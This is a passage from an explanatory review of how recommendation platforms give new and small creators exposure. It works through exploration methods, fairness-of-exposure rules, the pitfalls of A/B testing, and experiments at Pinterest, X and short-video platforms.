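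With the reserved places, the number of videos that gained more than 100 positive interactions within a week rose by 119%, and the number that gained more than 1,000 rose by 58.5%. Over three months, the numbers that passed 10,000, 1 million and 10 million each rose by about 50%. Part of the increase may be due to a larger supply, because creators in the treatment group also began to produce more videos that found an audience.

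### How a bad first audience can sink a good post

Suppose 20% of people interested in bicycle repair would like Ana's video, but only 2% of everyone else. If a tenth of her 100 trial viewers are interested in repair, she can expect about 4 likes, and the video will probably miss a threshold of 5. If all 100 are interested, she can expect 20. The ranking model is then trained on the trial results, so a poor result can also lower its predictions for people who would have liked the video.

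Ordinary recommenders make such mismatches likely because they pick the best post for each viewer. The platform may already have several excellent videos for repair enthusiasts, so it shows Ana's video to people for whom it has nothing better. A system that picked the best viewers for each post would show her video to the enthusiasts.

AliBoost is designed to address this problem. Shen and colleagues assume that the ordinary exposure an item earns rises steeply with its click rate during the trial. The system shows the item to a viewer only if its predicted click rate for that viewer is above a threshold. The threshold rises when the trial is using up its impressions too quickly, so that they don't all go to the first people who open the app. It is also higher for people who rarely use the app or have just scrolled past many new items.

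Without this selection, the click rate of new items fell by 45%, and the number of ordinary recommendations they received per trial impression fell by 21%. The second drop suggests that a badly chosen first audience does lasting harm, at least to products in a shop.

*Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler filter on short videos at Google. The filter doesn't show a video to viewers whose predicted satisfaction is more than two standard deviations below the video's estimated average. If the average is 30% after about 100 impressions, the standard deviation is 4.6 points and the cutoff is about 21%. With the same average after 1,000 impressions, the cutoff rises to 27%.

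The filter reduced trial impressions by 20%, but because the remaining impressions were better chosen, the number of videos that the main system could recommend grew by 10%. The filter has little effect on who sees a video first, however. If the prior is 20% with the weight of ten impressions, the cutoff for an unseen video is below zero, so the filter blocks no viewers.

The Chinese company Kuaishou goes further and reverses the recommender. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each new upload triggers a search for viewers. The search gives extra weight to people likely to leave likes and comments, because creators can see those but not how long someone watched.

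Choosing viewers for a new post raises problems that ordinary recommenders don't have. A post is always available to show, but only about 30% of Kuaishou's users open the app on a given day, and the most suitable viewers for one new video are often the most suitable for thousands of others. Kuaishou therefore searches only among people it expects to visit within a day, and removes each person from the list once it has assigned them a fixed number of posts.

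## Rules that guarantee new accounts a share of exposure

A platform stops giving a post trial exposure once it has learned enough, and it may give none to a post from which it expects to learn little. Exposure fairness gives accounts a firmer claim to exposure by tying what each post or account receives to a standard, such as an equal share, a guaranteed minimum or a share in proportion to merit. Merit usually means the engagement a post would get from people who saw it. Choosing a standard is partly a moral question, but the standards also differ greatly in what they require in practice, and some do little for newcomers.

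### Two posts and two positions

Suppose a list has two positions. The top position has an exposure of 1 and the second has 0.3, because fewer people look that far. Velo's video has an engagement rate of 8% and Ana's has 6%. We assume for now that the platform knows both rates exactly.

If Velo's video always comes first, it gets 3.3 times as much exposure as Ana's, although its engagement rate is only 1.33 times as high. The platform can narrow the gap by varying the order across viewers. If it puts Velo first with probability p, Velo's average exposure is p + 0.3(1 − p) and Ana's is 0.3p + (1 − p). The exposure ratio falls to 1.33 when p is about 63%. Expected engagement per showing of the list then drops about 5%, from 0.098 to 0.093.

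Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, extended this kind of calculation to lists of any length. They define the exposure of post i as

Exposure(i) = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼvⱼ

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that post i appears in position j, and vⱼ is the fraction of viewers who look at that position. The platform writes its fairness standard as an equation in these probabilities. A standard technique called linear programming then finds the probabilities that serve viewers best while satisfying the equation. Any such solution is equivalent to a mixture of fixed rankings, from which the system draws one for each viewer. With 50 posts, the mixture never needs more than 2,402 rankings.

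The table applies four possible rules to the example.

| Rule | How often Velo comes first | Ana's exposure | Engagement lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure for equally good posts | 100% | 0.30 | 0% |
| Guaranteed minimum of 0.4 | 86% | 0.40 | 2% |
| Exposure in proportion to merit | 63% | 0.56 | 5% |
| Equal exposure for all | 50% | 0.65 | 7% |

The first rule changes nothing here because the two posts are not equally good. Equal exposure for all lowers the quality of the ranking more when posts differ more in quality. Singh and Joachims give an example of six job applicants, three men and three women, whose relevance to employers ranges from 0.76 to 0.81, with the men slightly ahead. Giving the two groups equal average exposure lowers the quality of the ranking by only 0.4%. But the rule ignores relevance, so it would produce the same ranking if the women's scores were close to zero.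 By a rough calculation, employers would then lose about a fifth of the ranking's value.

A rule that treats new accounts as one group can also leave some of them with little or no exposure, because a platform can satisfy it by giving most of the group's exposure to a single newcomer. Singh and Joachims acknowledge that unequal treatment can persist within a group, and note that their method also works for groups with only one member.

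### Limits of the merit rule

Exposure in proportion to merit is sometimes impossible. If Ana's engagement rate were 1%, Velo's video would be eight times as good as Ana's, but the two positions could give it at most 3.3 times the exposure. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) therefore uses a one-sided version of the rule, which only stops better posts from getting more exposure than their merit warrants. Always putting Velo first would satisfy that version here.

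The rule also falls short if creators care more about likes than impressions, because it doesn't make engagement proportional to merit. With exposure in proportion to merit, Velo gets about 59 engagements per 1,000 showings of the list and Ana gets 33, a ratio of 1.78, because Velo has both more exposure and a higher engagement rate. To bring that ratio down to 1.33, the ratio of their merits, the platform has to give both posts the same exposure.

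Who sees a post matters too. Ana could get all the exposure the rule requires from people with little interest in repairs. She would then get more likes if she swapped audiences with Velo, which economists call envy. *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) proves that rankings can satisfy the merit rule and still leave some items with a lot of envy.

### Keeping accounts over time

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply the merit rule to a series of rankings instead of a lottery. An account's total attention over the series should be proportional to its total relevance:

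Σ attention(i) / Σ relevance(i) is the same for every account i

The system keeps a running balance for each account and moves up those that have received too little attention. In the two-post example, the top position gets 77% of the attention, while Velo's share of the merit is 57%. After one ranking with Velo first, Velo has received 20 percentage points more attention than it merits, so Ana goes first in the next. The first five rankings put Velo, Ana, Velo, Velo and Ana on top, and over time Velo comes first in about 63% of rankings.

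Biega and colleagues limit how much quality any single ranking may lose. Putting Ana first lowers a ranking's expected engagement by 14%, so a platform that allows a loss of at most 10% can never put her first. Biega and colleagues also mention limiting the average loss instead, which would let the platform put her first in some rankings.

This rule gives newcomers no special help. A new account starts with a balance of zero, which places it behind every established account that has received less attention than it deserved. Balances also take time to even out, and this took longer in a test with people who answered questions on StackExchange, because each person appeared in relatively few rankings. Ana's video would have the same problem, because it is a candidate in few feeds.

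A system can also make up an account's missing exposure in the wrong place. If Ana's repair videos have had too little exposure among cyclists, the system can reduce the shortfall by promoting them in feeds where they are less relevant. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by applying its standard separately to each information need, such as a particular search. For each need, all items of the same relevance grade should get the same exposure on average, and items with higher grades should come first.

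If each position gets a fraction γ of the exposure of the one above, each of m posts in the top grade should get

(1 − γᵐ) / (m(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.3, equal treatment gives each post an exposure of 0.65 when there are two posts and 0.14 when there are ten, so it helps a newcomer less when there are more posts.

The result depends heavily on where the platform draws the line between grades. Ana's exposure is 0.65 if 6% and 8% fall in the same grade, but 0.30 if the line is at 7%. Coarse grades do have an advantage for new accounts, because a platform may be able to tell that a post is good long before it can distinguish 6% from 8%.

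### A guaranteed minimum

A platform needs to know less about accounts' merit if it only guarantees each one a minimum amount of exposure. Patro, Biswas and colleagues (2020), in *FairRec*, compare this guarantee to a minimum wage, which sets a lower limit on pay without making pay equal. If m viewers each see k recommendations and there are n producers, the highest minimum a platform can guarantee every producer is mk/n recommendations, rounded down.

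In feed P from the earlier example, 100 accounts share 10,000 impressions, and ninety of them get 20 each. A guaranteed minimum could be at most 100 impressions, which would give every account the same exposure. Raising the ninety accounts to 40 would take 1,800 impressions from the top ten, or 22% of their total. On a platform with many producers and few viewers, even the highest possible minimum is tiny. One of FairRec's tests used data on 1,892 listeners and 17,632 artists from the music site Last.fm. With 20 recommendations per listener, each artist could be guaranteed at most two recommendations.

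FairRec first makes a limited number of copies of each product. Viewers take turns choosing the product predicted to suit them best among those still available, which spreads the loss of relevance across viewers. If the copies run out before the lists are full, the system fills the remaining places with each viewer's best matches. Every producer gets some exposure, and with n producers and k recommendations per viewer, at least n − k producers get the full minimum. With 1,000 viewers, 20 recommendations each and 500 producers, the minimum is 40 recommendations, and at least 96% of producers are guaranteed to get it. *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (2022) extends the proof to lower minimums. In the same example, at least 98% of producers would be guaranteed a minimum of 20.

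In tests on past data, producers lost up to 20% of their previous exposure on average, and the popular ones bore the loss. The recommendations' predicted value to viewers fell only slightly. But FairRec counts all places in a list equally, so a platform could meet the minimum by always putting newcomers last. A minimum weighted by position would prevent this.

### Merit has to be estimated

The rules discussed so far assume that the platform knows how good each post is. Singh and Joachims make this assumption but acknowledge that real estimates may be biased. Biega and colleagues use the system's own predictions as the best available measure of what an account deserves. Those predictions are least reliable for new accounts, so a rule that allocates exposure by estimated merit can repeat the error it should protect them from.

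Suppose Ana's video really has an engagement rate of 8%, the same as Velo's, but the model predicts 4%. The merit rule then puts Velo first in 81% of showings and gives Ana an exposure of 0.43 instead of 0.65. The result would still pass a fairness audit based on the same predictions. Ana's exposure is nonetheless higher than the 0.30 she would get without the rule, and her video comes first in 19% of showings, which gives the platform data to correct its prediction. Using observed engagement instead of predictions would be worse at the start, because a video with no likes after five impressions would have a merit of zero and so be entitled to no exposure.

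A platform can stop using merit to allocate exposure while its estimates of merit are poor. Biega and colleagues suggest distributing attention equally when a platform suspects that its scores are biased and can't confidently correct them. For brand-new posts, this is simple and hard to get wrong, but it gives spam as much exposure as excellent videos.

A platform can instead base exposure on the whole range of plausible engagement rates. It could put each post first with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the data so far. Thompson sampling, described earlier as a method of exploration, does this. As a fairness rule, it means each post is entitled to that share of top positions. In the earlier run, Ana's share would start at 9% and reach 63% after 60 impressions.

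The share of exposure she starts with depends on the prior, and the rule stops protecting her once the data are clear. If the platform becomes certain that the rates are 8% and 6%, Velo always comes first and again gets 3.3 times the exposure. To limit that gap, the platform would still need a rule such as proportional exposure.

### Comparing creators in pairs

A platform could collect better estimates from the start instead of correcting for bad ones. In the simulation by Jaoua and colleagues described earlier, much depended on the order in which viewers encountered creators. In October 2025, the researchers proposed balancing that order.

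The platform forms every ordered pair of creators and assigns an equal number of viewers to each pair. These viewers see the first creator of their pair in the first round and the second creator in the second round. With three creators, A, B and C, ranked from best to worst, the groups are AB, AC, BA, BC, CA and CB. If each group has one viewer, every creator has two followers after the first round. In the second round, viewers follow the new creator only if they think that creator is better than the first. A gains two followers, B gains one and C gains none, for totals of 4, 3 and 2. Jaoua and colleagues proved that with any number of creators, the order by followers matches the order by quality after two rounds. The platform can then switch to any recommender.

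In simulations with 100 creators, each creator got a fair result in at least 80% of runs. Without the comparisons, at least one creator got a fair result in fewer than 60% of runs. Viewers found good creators about as quickly with the comparisons as without them.

The number of groups grows with the square of the number of creators. A hundred creators need 9,900 groups, and 100,000 would need about ten billion, which is more than the number of people on Earth. The less accurately viewers judge, the more of them each group needs. By the paper's formula, if viewers judge correctly 90% of the time, 22 per group are enough for a 95% chance that the better creator leads in a single comparison. If they judge correctly 60% of the time, each group needs 1,480.

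The guarantee also assumes that all viewers agree about quality. The researchers consider this most plausible for videos such as instructional ones, which is encouraging for Ana. But if most viewers prefer racing to repairs, comparisons across all viewers would measure the popularity of her topic more than the quality of her work. The researchers report promising early results when tastes differ, but have not yet published a full test.

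A greater difficulty for Ana is that the method is designed for a new community in which nobody has followers. The researchers also simulated it with film ratings from MovieLens, starting with different amounts of past data. Its advantage disappeared at about 5% of the data, and above that, recommending popular films gave fairer results. By then many simulated viewers already followed a film they rated higher than the ones they were comparing, so the comparisons had little effect. The researchers suggest using new viewers, who have no such history, to check an established platform's rankings. That might help a new creator if the platform acts on what it finds.

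### Different rules for different ages

Different rules can apply at different stages of a post's life. *Crafting Tomorrow* (Saket, Agarwal and Mehrotra, 2024) divides the life of a post on ShareChat, an Indian video platform, into four phases. At first, there are no data about how people react to the post. In the growth phase, reactions begin to show who likes it. In the mature phase, it has enough data for full personalisation, and eventually it expires. Saket and colleagues argue that each phase needs a different strategy and that decisions in the first affect all the others.

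They do not define a fairness standard for each phase, but the rules above fit the phases fairly well. A guaranteed minimum of exposure makes sense at first, when the platform knows least about merit. A rule that accounts for uncertainty suits the growth phase, and exposure in proportion to merit becomes workable at maturity.

ShareChat guarantees new posts a minimum number of views. Saket and colleagues compared minimums of 80, 160 and 240. Higher minimums helped more posts reach large audiences and stay active for longer, but each increase helped less than the one before. With about two million new posts a day, a minimum of 80 requires 160 million views a day, and a minimum of 240 requires 480 million. The researchers warn that viewers would suffer without a cap on new posts' exposure, because new posts generally perform worse than mature ones.

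A platform could also guarantee every post 80 views and still favour some posts through timing and placement. News posts were much less likely to reach 1,000 views if their guaranteed views came late, while the delay made little difference to humorous videos. Views in a full-screen feed that plays videos automatically led to more subsequent views than views in a grid of thumbnails.

### Fair to new posts or to new accounts

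New posts compete with one another as well as with old ones. *Fairness among New Items in Cold Start Recommender Systems* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2021) covers only the competition among new items. Its fairness standard is based on how highly a system ranks each new item for the people who would like it, and the aim is to improve the results of the worst-off items as much as possible. This follows the philosopher John Rawls, who judged inequalities by how they affect those who have least. Unlike equal exposure, the standard doesn't require a platform to hold back items that are doing well.

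Zhu and colleagues scored each item from 0 (never in the top 100 for anyone who would like it) to 1 (always first for those people). On one set of film ratings, the worst-off fifth of new films scored zero under a leading recommender, while the best-off tenth averaged 0.23. The worst-off films did better in a random order. Zhu and colleagues explain that models learn what content attracts people from popular old items, then favour new items with similar content. *On Inherited Popularity Bias in Cold-Start Item Recommendation* (2025) examines the same mechanism and also reports many new items that the system recommended to none of the people who would have liked them.

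Zhu and colleagues' best correction raised the average score of new films by 37% but lowered the quality of viewers' recommendations by about 2.5%. The lowest-scoring tenth of new films still scored only 0.007, when a perfect system could have given them 0.139.

These new films competed only with one another, so the results don't show how they would do against old ones. *Configurable Fairness for New Item Recommendation Considering Entry Time of Items* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that recommenders give too much exposure to items that have been around longer. In *Enhancing New-item Fairness in Dynamic Recommender Systems*, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2025) divided data from the games platform Steam into successive stages and added new games at each one. By the fifth stage, the added games accounted for 51% of users' real interactions, but two standard recommenders hardly ever suggested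 them. A model designed for cold start suggested them more often, but their share of its recommendations was still far below 51%.

The 2025 paper's standard compares the mix of old and new items in each user's recommendations with the mix in that user's history. This allows for people who prefer familiar things. But if a platform has rarely shown someone new posts, that person's history will contain few of them, and under this standard that lack of exposure will count as a preference for older posts.

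Exposure can be entirely fair among new posts but entirely unfair between new and old ones, or the reverse. Suppose 20 equally good posts share 10,000 impressions. Ten are old posts from established accounts, five are new posts from established accounts, and five are new posts from new accounts.

| | Each old post | Each new post, established account | Each new post, new account |
|---|---|---|---|
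| Feed R | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| Feed S | 500 | 1,000 | 0 |

Feed R gives every new post the same exposure, but only a ninth of what an old post gets. In feed S, new and old posts both average 500 impressions, yet new accounts get none. A platform that checked only the average for new posts would miss this, because the impressions on Velo's new videos would offset the lack of impressions on Ana's.

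Whoever designs a rule also has to decide whether its guarantee applies to posts or to accounts. Patro and colleagues suggest that producers with more products could get proportionally more exposure. At the posting rates in the earlier example, that would guarantee Velo 35 times as much exposure as Ana. A guarantee for each account would give both the same minimum, and a guarantee for new accounts alone would help only Ana.

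## What exposure for newcomers costs and gives viewers

When the feed shows Ben a video by Ana instead of one by Velo, the downside is immediate and easy to measure, but the benefit comes slowly and standard experiments miss most of it.

### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the benefit

In an A/B test, a platform randomly splits its users into a treatment group, which gets a change, and a control group, which doesn't, and compares the two. The method works if the change affects only the treatment group, but exploration also affects the control group because both draw on the same pool of posts. Once viewers in the treatment group have shown that Ana's video is good, the main recommender starts showing it to the control group too. Experimenters call this kind of error interference.

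In the exploration example at the start, a trial lost 3 points of engagement and gained 17 on average. Suppose X tests such trials on only half of its viewers. That half, the treatment group, bears the whole loss of 3, but both halves share the gain equally, at 8.5 points each. The treatment group ends up 5.5 points better off and the control group 8.5. The test therefore shows a loss of 3 points, although the trials left viewers as a whole 14 points better off. Changing the size of the groups doesn't help, because the gain per viewer is the same in both and cancels out.

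Su and colleagues say that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often find neutral or even negative effects on engagement. But in their own six-week A/B test of Thompson sampling, the number of satisfied viewers rose steadily, and people reacted positively to videos on 1.25% more topics. Both groups had access to whatever the trials discovered, so those discoveries can't explain the gain. The researchers suggest that the trials helped viewers find new interests, and that people using this short-video feed prefer fresh videos anyway. In such a feed, exploration may not make viewers' experience worse, even in the short run.

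### Splitting the posts as well as the viewers

In Su and colleagues' test of reserved places, described earlier, each group of viewers saw only its own group's videos, so discoveries in one group did not carry over to the other. The researchers often keep all of a creator's videos in the same group, since a hit in one group could otherwise help that creator's videos in the other.

Viewers and videos have to be split in the same proportion, so that 5% of viewers explore 5% of the videos. If 5% of viewers explored all the videos, each new video would get about a twentieth of the trial impressions it would get after a full launch, and few would graduate. With proportional groups, the viewers who were shown the trial impressions also get the whole 17-point gain in the example, and the test correctly shows a benefit of 14 points.

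The rise in successful videos in that test is good evidence that exploration turns up more videos that people like. But it doesn't show that viewers are better off, because they may already have had more good videos than they could watch.

Su and colleagues tested that separately by shrinking the pool of videos. For four weeks, they hid a random share of all videos from some viewers. The hidden videos stayed the same for each viewer but differed between viewers, so no video disappeared from the platform. The retrieval stage fetched extra candidates to give the ranking model as many to choose from as before.

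The number of satisfied viewers fell, and the drop grew over the four weeks, roughly in proportion to the reduction in discoverable videos. Su and colleagues conclude that exploration improves viewers' experience in the long run because it enlarges the pool of discoverable videos.

The weak point is inferring the effect of adding videos from the effect of removing them. Hiding a random tenth of all videos takes away a tenth of a viewer's favourites, including Velo's old hits. Adding the same number of newcomers' videos might matter much less. Su and colleagues considered hiding only the videos that exploration had found, but the result would have depended on which exploration system they used. They warn that the straight-line relationship may hold only within a range, and that the benefit may level off as the pool grows.

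### Pinterest's objections

Gudmundsson and colleagues rejected this design for Pinterest. Pinterest has a search engine and two main recommendation feeds, each with several retrieval systems that draw on different pools of images, videos and products. Dividing all of these consistently would take too many resources. Viewers in a 5% test would also see only 5% of the posts, so their behaviour would be a poor guide to how people behave when every post is available. The smaller pool would also make Pinterest worse for those viewers, which limits how many tests the company can run at once.

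The last objection is consistent with Su and colleagues' own result that viewers with fewer videos are less satisfied. The objection about viewers' behaviour matters most here. It barely affects a count of successful videos, but it means splitting the posts can't accurately measure what viewers gain from exploration.

For everyday decisions, Pinterest still uses ordinary A/B tests, but it measures success by engagement with under-explored posts. Counting engagement instead of impressions keeps a change from looking successful just because it shows people more new posts. Some interference remains, since a post that does well in the treatment group can also gain an audience in the control group, which makes the change look less effective than it is. Gudmundsson and colleagues consider this effect minimal because a post drops out of the count the day after it graduates, and two small groups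 of users mostly see different posts.

This measure is only a stand-in for the benefit to viewers. Pinterest checks that benefit with a long-term holdout, in which a group of users goes without a feature.

### A year without new posts

People in Pinterest's holdout see only Pins created before the experiment began, in search and in both feeds. Everyone else also sees newer ones, so a simple comparison would favour them because they have more Pins to choose from. Pinterest therefore removes Pins at random from the comparison group's pool, as many as have been added since the start. If the pool held 100 million Pins at the start and people have since added 20 million, Pinterest removes 20 million, and both groups choose from 100 million. It selects the Pins to remove using their ID numbers, so the same ones stay hidden every time.

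Pinterest examined whether viewers do better with a fresher pool of the same size, whereas Su and colleagues' experiment tested a larger pool.

Gudmundsson and colleagues report that long-term gains in retention, meaning that people keep coming back, outweighed the short-term losses from exploration. A test of only a few weeks could therefore have led Pinterest to drop a system that was beneficial overall.

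The company's main measure is the successful session, a visit that meets an internal definition of success. The table shows how the holdout results and two related measures changed from 2024 to 2025.

| Measure | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Extra successful sessions due to new posts, North America | +24% |
| Extra successful sessions due to new posts, other countries | +49% |
| Extra shopping sessions due to new posts, North America | +63% |
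| Extra shopping sessions due to new posts, other countries | +29% |
| Posts that graduated within 28 days | +41% |
| Successful content providers | +99% |

Each holdout measures how many extra sessions new posts bring, and the first four figures in the table compare that extra amount between two years. They do not mean that people used Pinterest 24% or 49% more.

In the 2025 holdout, new posts raised shopping sessions by 18.5%. According to Gudmundsson and colleagues, that was 5.3 times the gain in other sessions in North America, so the gain in other sessions was about 3.5%. If that gain had grown by 24% in a year, it would have risen by about 0.7 percentage points, from about 2.8% in 2024.

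Within a single year, the holdout is a randomised experiment, so it is strong evidence that new posts bring people back to Pinterest. The comparison between years is weaker evidence because other things could have changed besides Pinterest's system. For example, if merchants uploaded better product listings in 2025, new posts would have become more valuable even with the old ranking. The rises in graduated posts and successful providers have the same weakness because they are also simple comparisons of one year with the next.

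Randomised holdouts on each part of the site give firmer evidence that the system itself had an effect. Since the second half of 2024, improvements to the system have raised engagement with under-explored posts by 37% in the home feed, 27% in Related Pins and 13% in search. Part of these gains for new posts may have come at the expense of old ones.

The holdout also can't separate newcomers from established accounts. It compares Pinterest with and without new posts, and Velo's new videos would count as new just as Ana's would. It doesn't isolate the effect of exploration either, because some new posts would find an audience without special treatment. The especially large gain for shopping is probably weak evidence about newcomers like Ana, because shoppers have good reasons to want current products, and many of those come from merchants who were already selling them elsewhere.

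The number of successful providers is more relevant to newcomers. Pinterest counts a provider as successful if its posts get more than a certain share of the site's total engagement, so the 99% rise suggests that engagement became less concentrated on a few large providers. But the additional providers could be medium-sized accounts that had been on Pinterest for years.

### Showing fewer stars

Another way to make room for smaller accounts is to show less of the largest ones. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, using a video platform that had more than 380 million daily users in 2023. The platform classed about 0.3% of creators as highly popular. For eight days in January 2021, its recommender left out a random 15% of these creators for a tenth of all users and showed the next videos on each user's list instead.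 Another tenth of users served as the control group.

The researchers analysed 100,000 users who had both watched and uploaded at least one video in the previous month. Treated users saw creators who had about 26% fewer followers than the creators the control group saw. Treated users spent 1.34% less time watching but uploaded 2.71% more videos. Their videos got about as many likes, comments and shares as the control group's, so there was no sign that the additional videos were worse.

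Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra uploads. People who watch less have more time to make videos, and people who see lesser-known creators may feel they have a chance too. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

A platform would gain from this change if it valued the extra videos more than the lost watching time. Because these users' uploads rose by 2.71% and their watching time fell by 1.34%, about half as much, all their uploads together would have to be worth more than about half as much to the platform as all their watching time. These users supplied roughly 90% of the platform's videos but only 30% of its watching time. If everyone else also watched 1.34% less and uploaded no more than before, all the platform's uploads would have to be worth more than about 55% as much as all its watching time.

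Interference affects this test too, because both groups shared the pool that the extra videos went into. The experiment therefore could not show whether a larger supply would eventually recover some of the lost time.

### How much popularity is best

To find the best level of popularity, Zeng and colleagues built a model of how users divide their free time. In simplified form, each user chooses the time spent watching (x), the number of uploads (y) and the time left for other leisure (o) to maximise

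A ln(x + 1) + By + o

Making videos takes time, and each additional video on the same day takes longer than the last. The appeal of watching, A, and the appeal of uploading, B, depend on the popularity R of the creators whom the user sees:

A = a₀ + a₁ log R

B = b₀ + b₁R/F

where F is the user's own number of followers. The estimates of a₁ were positive and those of b₁ negative, so more popular creators make people watch more and upload less.

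The two effects grow at different rates. Replacing creators who have 100,000 followers with creators who have 200,000 adds no more to the appeal of watching than going from 10,000 to 20,000, but it discourages uploading ten times as much. Beyond some point, the loss in uploads from showing more popular creators therefore outweighs the gain in watching time. The researchers estimated the size of each effect from data but chose the shapes of the curves themselves, and the optimal level of popularity depends on both.

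In the model, dividing by F makes small creators the most discouraged. If the creators in the feed have 100,000 followers, the ratio R/F is 10 for someone with 10,000 followers and more than 8,000 for Ana, who has twelve.

The researchers then combined watching time and uploads into a total value, using the platform's confidential figure for the value of an upload. If uploads were given no value, the best feed had the most popular creators the simulation allowed, at the 99th percentile of the videos people upload, which was roughly what the platform was already doing. When uploads were counted, the optimum fell to the 94th percentile, and total value rose by 5%. Choosing a separate popularity level for each of four groups of users raised it by 7%.

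| Group of users | Share of users | Best level of popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading very sensitive to popularity | 33% | 71st percentile |
| Both effects small | 31% | 98th percentile |
| Both effects small | 27% | 98th percentile |
| Watching very sensitive to popularity | 8% | 99th percentile |

At the 94th percentile, the typical creator in the feed would still be more popular than those behind 94% of uploaded videos. The result therefore supports a modest shift away from the biggest stars, but gives little support to a boost for accounts like Ana's. The 71st percentile for the first group is a larger change, though it probably lies far outside the range the experiment tested.

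The model also overstated the effects of the experiment it was fitted to, predicting that watching time would fall by nearly 2% and uploads would rise by 3.54%. Zeng and colleagues add that their users were unusually active, that most people would probably be better off with the most popular videos, and that the model leaves out long-term changes in who becomes popular.

### X's boost for mutual follows

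X changed its ranking in July 2026 to favour mutual follows (pairs of accounts that follow each other). The evidence on this change is mostly statements by Nikita Bier, then X's head of product. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes his announcement, in which he said that the algorithm had lacked data on mutual follows and that replies had come to feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize". Bier gave reasons for the change but no test results.

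In August, after leaving that job, Bier told users that X had given the reply prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts and that this had cut ragebait (posts designed to make people angry) by an order of magnitude (404 Media, 2026). The published August settings raise the reply weight for mutual follows from 5 to 20, a fourfold increase, so Bier may have meant the 15 points added. Outsiders can't check the ragebait claim without the underlying data.

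One user's count suggests that the July change was noticeable. *Twitter Thoughts For You* (thezvi, 2026) reports that 27% of the posts in that user's For You feed came from accounts the user followed in April, compared with 37% of the first 300 posts after the change. Other users wrote that they now saw almost nothing but mutual follows, and some wanted more posts from strangers. A before-and-after count of one person's feed is weak evidence, especially since X often changes its algorithm.

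The change depends on who follows whom, not on how new or small an account is, so it doesn't test a boost for new accounts. The higher reply weight would raise the score of Ana's video from 0.087 to 0.267 for someone she follows who also follows her. For Ben, who doesn't follow her, the score would stay the same, while posts from his own mutual follows would move up. If strangers' share of his feed fell from 73% to 63%, as it did in that user's count, strangers would lose about a seventh of their places. Newcomers who join with friends may gain from such a change, but those who need to reach strangers could easily lose.

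### Engagement and satisfaction

Most of these results concern engagement rather than satisfaction, which is whether people are glad they spent their time in the app. Ben's watching time would be higher if he watched racing clips for twenty minutes and regretted it than if he watched Ana's two-minute video, fixed his wheel and put the phone away.

Replies can mislead in the same way. Bier said that predicting replies had been the largest cause of ragebait on X, because angry replies led the system to show people more of it. In the experiment with celebrities who told viewers to go to sleep, a boost raised app use between 1 and 5 a.m., which a platform that measured only time spent would have counted as a success.

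Zeng and colleagues measured watching time, so their 1.34% may represent videos that people were sorry to lose or videos they didn't mind losing. Pinterest's count of successful sessions is meant to capture more than time, but it still measures use, based on the company's internal definition.

Of these studies, only those by Su and colleagues measured satisfaction, and only indirectly. The platform surveys some viewers about what they have watched, and a model uses the answers to predict how satisfied others are. The researchers then count how many people each day had interactions predicted to be satisfactory. The count can fall because people enjoy the videos less or because fewer people open the app. The predictions may also be less reliable for new videos, because few people have answered surveys about them.

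Even so, these two experiments are the best available evidence that exploration can leave viewers more satisfied. In one, satisfaction rose when the ranking system explored more, and in the other it fell when viewers had fewer videos to choose from. Neither experiment tested an equity boost.

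## What extra exposure does to creators

An equity boost reduces engagement in the short run, so the case for one depends partly on what newcomers do with the exposure. Ana might post more, make better videos, or stay on X when she would otherwise have left. Experiments show that creators post a little more when they get more exposure. There is much less evidence on quality, and almost none on whether newcomers stay.

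### Taking small creators' videos away

Hu, Huang and Zhang's *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development* analyses two randomised experiments that a large short-video platform in Asia ran in 2022. It defines small creators as those with fewer than 1,000 followers, who make up about 99% of creators on the platform.

In December, the platform blocked a random half of small creators' videos from the candidate pools of 4.5 million viewers for about ten days and left the pools of 9.1 million other viewers unchanged. Viewers with the smaller pools watched for 0.33% longer. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04% to 0.6%, so the effect is probably real but small.

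If a recommender ranked videos perfectly by expected watching time, giving it fewer videos to choose from couldn't increase watching time. The platform must therefore have been showing some small creators' videos that held attention for less time than the alternatives. It may have overestimated how long people would watch them, been testing them, or been aiming at something besides watching time. Viewers watched nearly to the end in 16% of views of small creators' videos, compared with 36% for other creators. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign of lower quality, though poor matching of videos to viewers could also contribute.

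The effect differed for the most active viewers, who are 1.8% of viewers but account for 42% of watching time. Hu and colleagues conclude that these viewers watched less because they value variety. The difference between active viewers and everyone else is statistically significant, but the drop among active viewers, about 0.1% by a rough calculation from the published estimates, is not. This weakens the case for the policy that Hu and colleagues recommend but did not test, which is to show small creators more to active viewers and less to everyone else.

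### More traffic for small creators

In the other experiment, the platform gave more ranking weight to videos from 480,048 small creators for two weeks in March 2022. Another 480,353 served as the control group. The boosted creators got 266% more exposure, or about 3.7 times as much.

| Outcome during the two weeks | Effect of the boost |
|---|---|
| Videos uploaded | +5.9% |
| Days with an upload | +2.9% |
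| Average video length | No clear change |
| Likes and comments per view | No clear change |
| Shares per view | +3.4% (borderline) |
| Creators' replies to comments, per video | +37% |
| New followers | +290% |

Creators uploaded few extra videos for such a large boost. At that rate, doubling a creator's exposure would produce about 3% more videos. Hu and colleagues count the extra replies as effort, but a video with more viewers probably gets more comments to reply to.

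Video quality, as measured by viewers' reactions, did not fall. It may have improved slightly, because a boost tends to bring in viewers who are less well matched to a video and would tend to react less favorably. But these measures cover only the 19% of creators who posted during the experiment, and the boost may have changed who posted.

The new followers went disproportionately to a few accounts. About 1% of the small creators had already been getting 79% of the group's views, and they gained roughly half of the extra followers. For the other 99%, the gain in followers was not statistically clear. The boost raised uploads by about 3% among the popular 1% and about 6% among the rest. Hu and colleagues say that output rose more among the popular creators, which is true of the number of videos because those creators already posted far more.

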